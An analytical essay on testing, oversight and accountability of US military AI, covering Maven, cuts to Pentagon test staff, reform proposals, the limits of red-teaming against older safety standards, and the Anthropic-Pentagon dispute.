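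The test cases must also resemble the conditions of use. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and two cameras make 24 combinations, so testing each with 3,000 cases takes 72,000 in total. If engineers then retrain the model, as Maven's contractors did overnight in the Ukraine war, the earlier results describe a model no longer in use. Repeating the old test shows whether the new version has lost any skills, but developers learn less from it each time they tune a model to pass it. The 2023 directive requires new tests when a weapon's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, but doesn't explain how to complete them overnight.

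A system can also change without new software. The building in Minab became a school while its record stayed the same, and Israeli officers reportedly got a different list from Lavender by lowering one number. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) list such changes of context among the main risks of decision-support systems. They add that, apart from physics-based models, few earlier computer models of combat have been adequately validated.

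The users also change. Maven gained so many users in 2026 that a 2025 trial with experienced staff would provide little evidence of how the new users handle its advice.

Instead of testing an AI system only once before approval, the military can keep testing it in use. In December 2025 GAO recommended that weapons testers work in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. But monitoring works only if someone finds out which outputs were wrong, and after a strike that can take months. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that when GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs.

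### Fewer testers and faster adoption

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* puts the starting number at 126. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89, and a defence official said at the time that 82 civilians worked there. These figures may count different things. GAO's table shows that the number of posts had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026.

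The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, by GAO's figures, the load rose from about three programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four. Some staff now oversee kinds of warfare they do not know well, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The office lost staff, and Hegseth eliminated all but one of its senior executive posts. The people in those posts had dealt on more equal terms with the generals and admirals in charge of weapons programmes. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that this affected how relevant the armed services thought the office was to their decisions. Military Times (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight to programmes on a faster purchasing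 track. Most of these programmes remain outside the office's oversight.

Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports Hegseth's reasons for the cuts. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required, and that these slowed delivery of the best systems to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Each service also has its own testers, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon, and the outside office exists partly to correct for that. GAO warned of hidden shortfalls but did not identify a weapon that had failed because of the cuts. Evidence of such failures would take time to appear, and a smaller office would find less of it.

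The Pentagon's separate office for responsible AI was also short of people, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk too. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. Bureaucracy Times calculates that 55% were complete, against a target of 76% for the previous fiscal year (*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). Officials counted finished tasks without measuring whether they had made any system more trustworthy.

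Adoption sped up over the same period. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered the services to adopt Maven. Hegseth called for "wartime speed" in a strategy published that January, and Trump's June memorandum blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while rivals went ahead with little regard for human oversight. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under the department's research chief has let it work much faster. Hegseth also wants a new command for drones and other autonomous systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that project leaders say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

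Officials have a good argument for approving models quickly, even apart from competition with rivals. Slow approval keeps troops on old models, which may make more mistakes than new ones. If an approved model errs in 5% of cases and its successor in 2%, a year's delay over 100,000 cases results in 3,000 additional errors. But this argument depends on knowing both error rates, which testers would have to measure.

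*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to give people real control over decisions made with AI. A defence official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. These positions are compatible, because an officer can be legally responsible for a decision that he had 20 seconds and no independent information to make. In that case, the rule assigns blame without making the mistake less likely, unless commanders are also held responsible for how much time and information they gave him.

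### Proposals and their costs

Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose that operators pass an examination before they use decision-support software in lethal operations. Limiting the requirement to lethal operations reduces the training time. A 40-hour course for all 100,000 Maven users would take four million hours, or about 2,000 working years. If one user in twenty helps to select targets, training only those users would take about 100 working years. The Army would also have to keep people in their posts after they qualify, rather than moving them on soon afterwards as it did with Patriot crews. An examination can test whether operators know that a detector struggles in snow, but they may still lack the time to act on that knowledge during a strike campaign.

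The Georgetown team also wants units to certify regularly that they can use the software properly, and to share performance data with the people who test it. These measures deal directly with systems that change after approval, but it is hard to decide how often units should certify. If a unit certifies every three months and the supplier updates the model every month, two in three versions go into use without a check. Certifying each version would be safer but would take staff away from their work twelve times a year. Units could save effort by running a short test after small updates and a full exercise after large ones, provided that someone other than the supplier decides which updates count as large.

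In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, asks Congress to make suppliers prove that a system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before they win a contract, when the buyer has the most influence. Each supplier would also fill in a "model card" listing the tests performed, the kind of training data, known failures and suitable uses. A card that listed snow as a known weakness would have been useful to Maven's users in Ukraine.

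But buyers would need experts to judge the cards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at several agencies said they had trouble getting data scientists to evaluate bids. Small firms might not be able to afford the tests. A supplier could also meet the explainability standard by adding heatmaps, which barely helped doctors resist a biased model. And a certificate issued before the contract describes the product before anyone has connected it to the military's databases, where the fault behind the Minab strike lay.

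The group also wants a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. This would make full autonomy harder to adopt by default, but it would not ensure a real check, since even 20 seconds was reportedly too short for Lavender's reviewers to check properly. Officials might also come to treat the minimum as a normal review time.

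Another proposal is to measure the readiness of users as well as technology. Engineers have long graded technology on a nine-level readiness scale, from a basic principle to proven use in operations. In 2021 the human-factors society HFES published a matching scale for people. By that standard, a chatbot that performs very well in the laboratory would still score low until typical analysts had used it successfully in realistic work. The Patriot's developers never tested whether crews could make up for its errors, which is the kind of gap such a scale exposes. Trials with real users are slow and expensive, and a good score for one unit may not carry over to another with less training. A single score could also hide the rare cases in which users follow bad advice, so testers would have to report those separately, as Joint Activity Testing does.

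Someone in each unit would have to keep track of all this. The Georgetown proposal for a responsible AI officer comes close to formalizing the role of the "integrators" whom Müller and colleagues describe. The officer would teach colleagues about the software, report incidents and record flaws, much as safety officers do after accidents. Before the Minab strike, such an officer might have noticed that some staff expected Maven to flag old records, and might have told them it did not.

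The integrator would need authority as well as a title. An officer who can only write reports could take the blame when a commander ignores them. The role would also draw on scarce people, and the Pentagon has not fully defined who belongs to its AI workforce. GAO reports that officials planned to assign job codes by September 2026 and said they needed more money to finish. Putting one full-time integrator in each large headquarters seems a better start than putting a part-time one in every unit, because databases, software and approval procedures meet at headquarters.

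### Red-teaming and older engineering standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think much of this debate starts from standards that are already too weak. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies have replaced the established meaning of "safety" with vaguer meanings of their own. In nuclear power and defence, engineers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then have to show that a system stays within that limit. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on tests of what a model can do.

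Red-teaming finds faults that ordinary tests miss, but it cannot show how often a system will fail in use, because the testers choose unusual cases on purpose. If they try 1,000 tricks and 20 succeed, the 2% success rate applies only to those tricks. Under MIL-STD-882E, an older standard that the US military uses for system safety, engineers list each hazard, rate its severity and estimate its probability. For a hazard that has not been eliminated, the lowest probability band is less than one in a million over the life of an item.

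Defenders of learned systems reply that these systems cannot meet such a standard. Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification, but nobody can specify what a truck looks like in pixels. No image detector errs as rarely as once in a million images, so a strict rule would exclude all of them, even though people make mistakes too. The military would lose benefits such as Maven's detection of the person hiding in bushes in Somalia.

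The reply is right about the network but weaker about the whole system, which the older standards cover. Suppose a detector mislabels one object in 50, and an analyst with good independent information catches nine of every ten mistakes. The system then mislabels one object in 500. If the analyst has time only to glance at the label and catches nothing, the error rate is still one in 50. An engineer assessing the hazard would therefore need evidence about the analyst's performance, which a red team that attacks only the model doesn't collect.

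MIL-STD-882E can permit a system that misses the lowest risk band, but an official with enough authority must accept the remaining risk, and more senior officials must accept the most serious risks. For a targeting system, an official would have to sign a statement such as "one in 50 of these labels will be wrong". This seems a reasonable requirement even for a system whose inner workings nobody can specify. The estimate would be rough, and an enemy could make it less accurate by changing tactics, so the approval would have to expire.

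Trump's memorandum uses some of the older terms. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance outside intended conditions. It orders standard testing methods within 120 days. Interpretability is not among the four properties, and the memorandum sets no acceptable failure rate for any of them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

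A supplier can also limit what a military system does by setting terms for the use of its model. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy the Pentagon adopted in January 2026, which requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its model for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

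The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. A company's rules are private, and the company can change them. If a commander depends on a model in a war, a dispute over its terms endangers operations. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, links the memorandum directly to the dispute with Anthropic.

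A contract for "any lawful use", on the other hand, would permit fully autonomous weapons that pass review or receive a waiver, because Directive 3000.09 prohibits no particular weapon. Manufacturers of other equipment set operating limits, and an AI developer may know better than a buyer where its model is unreliable. The ban on surveillance, however, is a judgement about civil liberties, on which a developer has no special technical knowledge. A company may still decline to sell a service it objects to. The legal question was whether the government could punish it for refusing and for saying why.

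Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a "supply chain risk" designation while it considered the case (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). On 27 August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026), which expected the government to fight the ruling.

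A week later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026) presents this as defiance of the judge, but the explanation may be simpler, because *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) notes that the Washington case concerns a separate designation under a different law.

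Neither side's position would have had much effect on cases where people approve what software recommends, because Anthropic's limit applied to fully autonomous weapons, and Claude was already in use in Maven during the war with Iran. Whoever is right, replacing Claude creates practical problems, since another model will make different mistakes and staff who have learned Claude's weaknesses will have to start again. The memorandum's remedy is to buy from several suppliers. That makes the military less dependent on any one company's policy, but each additional model needs its own tests, and the Pentagon has cut its evaluation staff.
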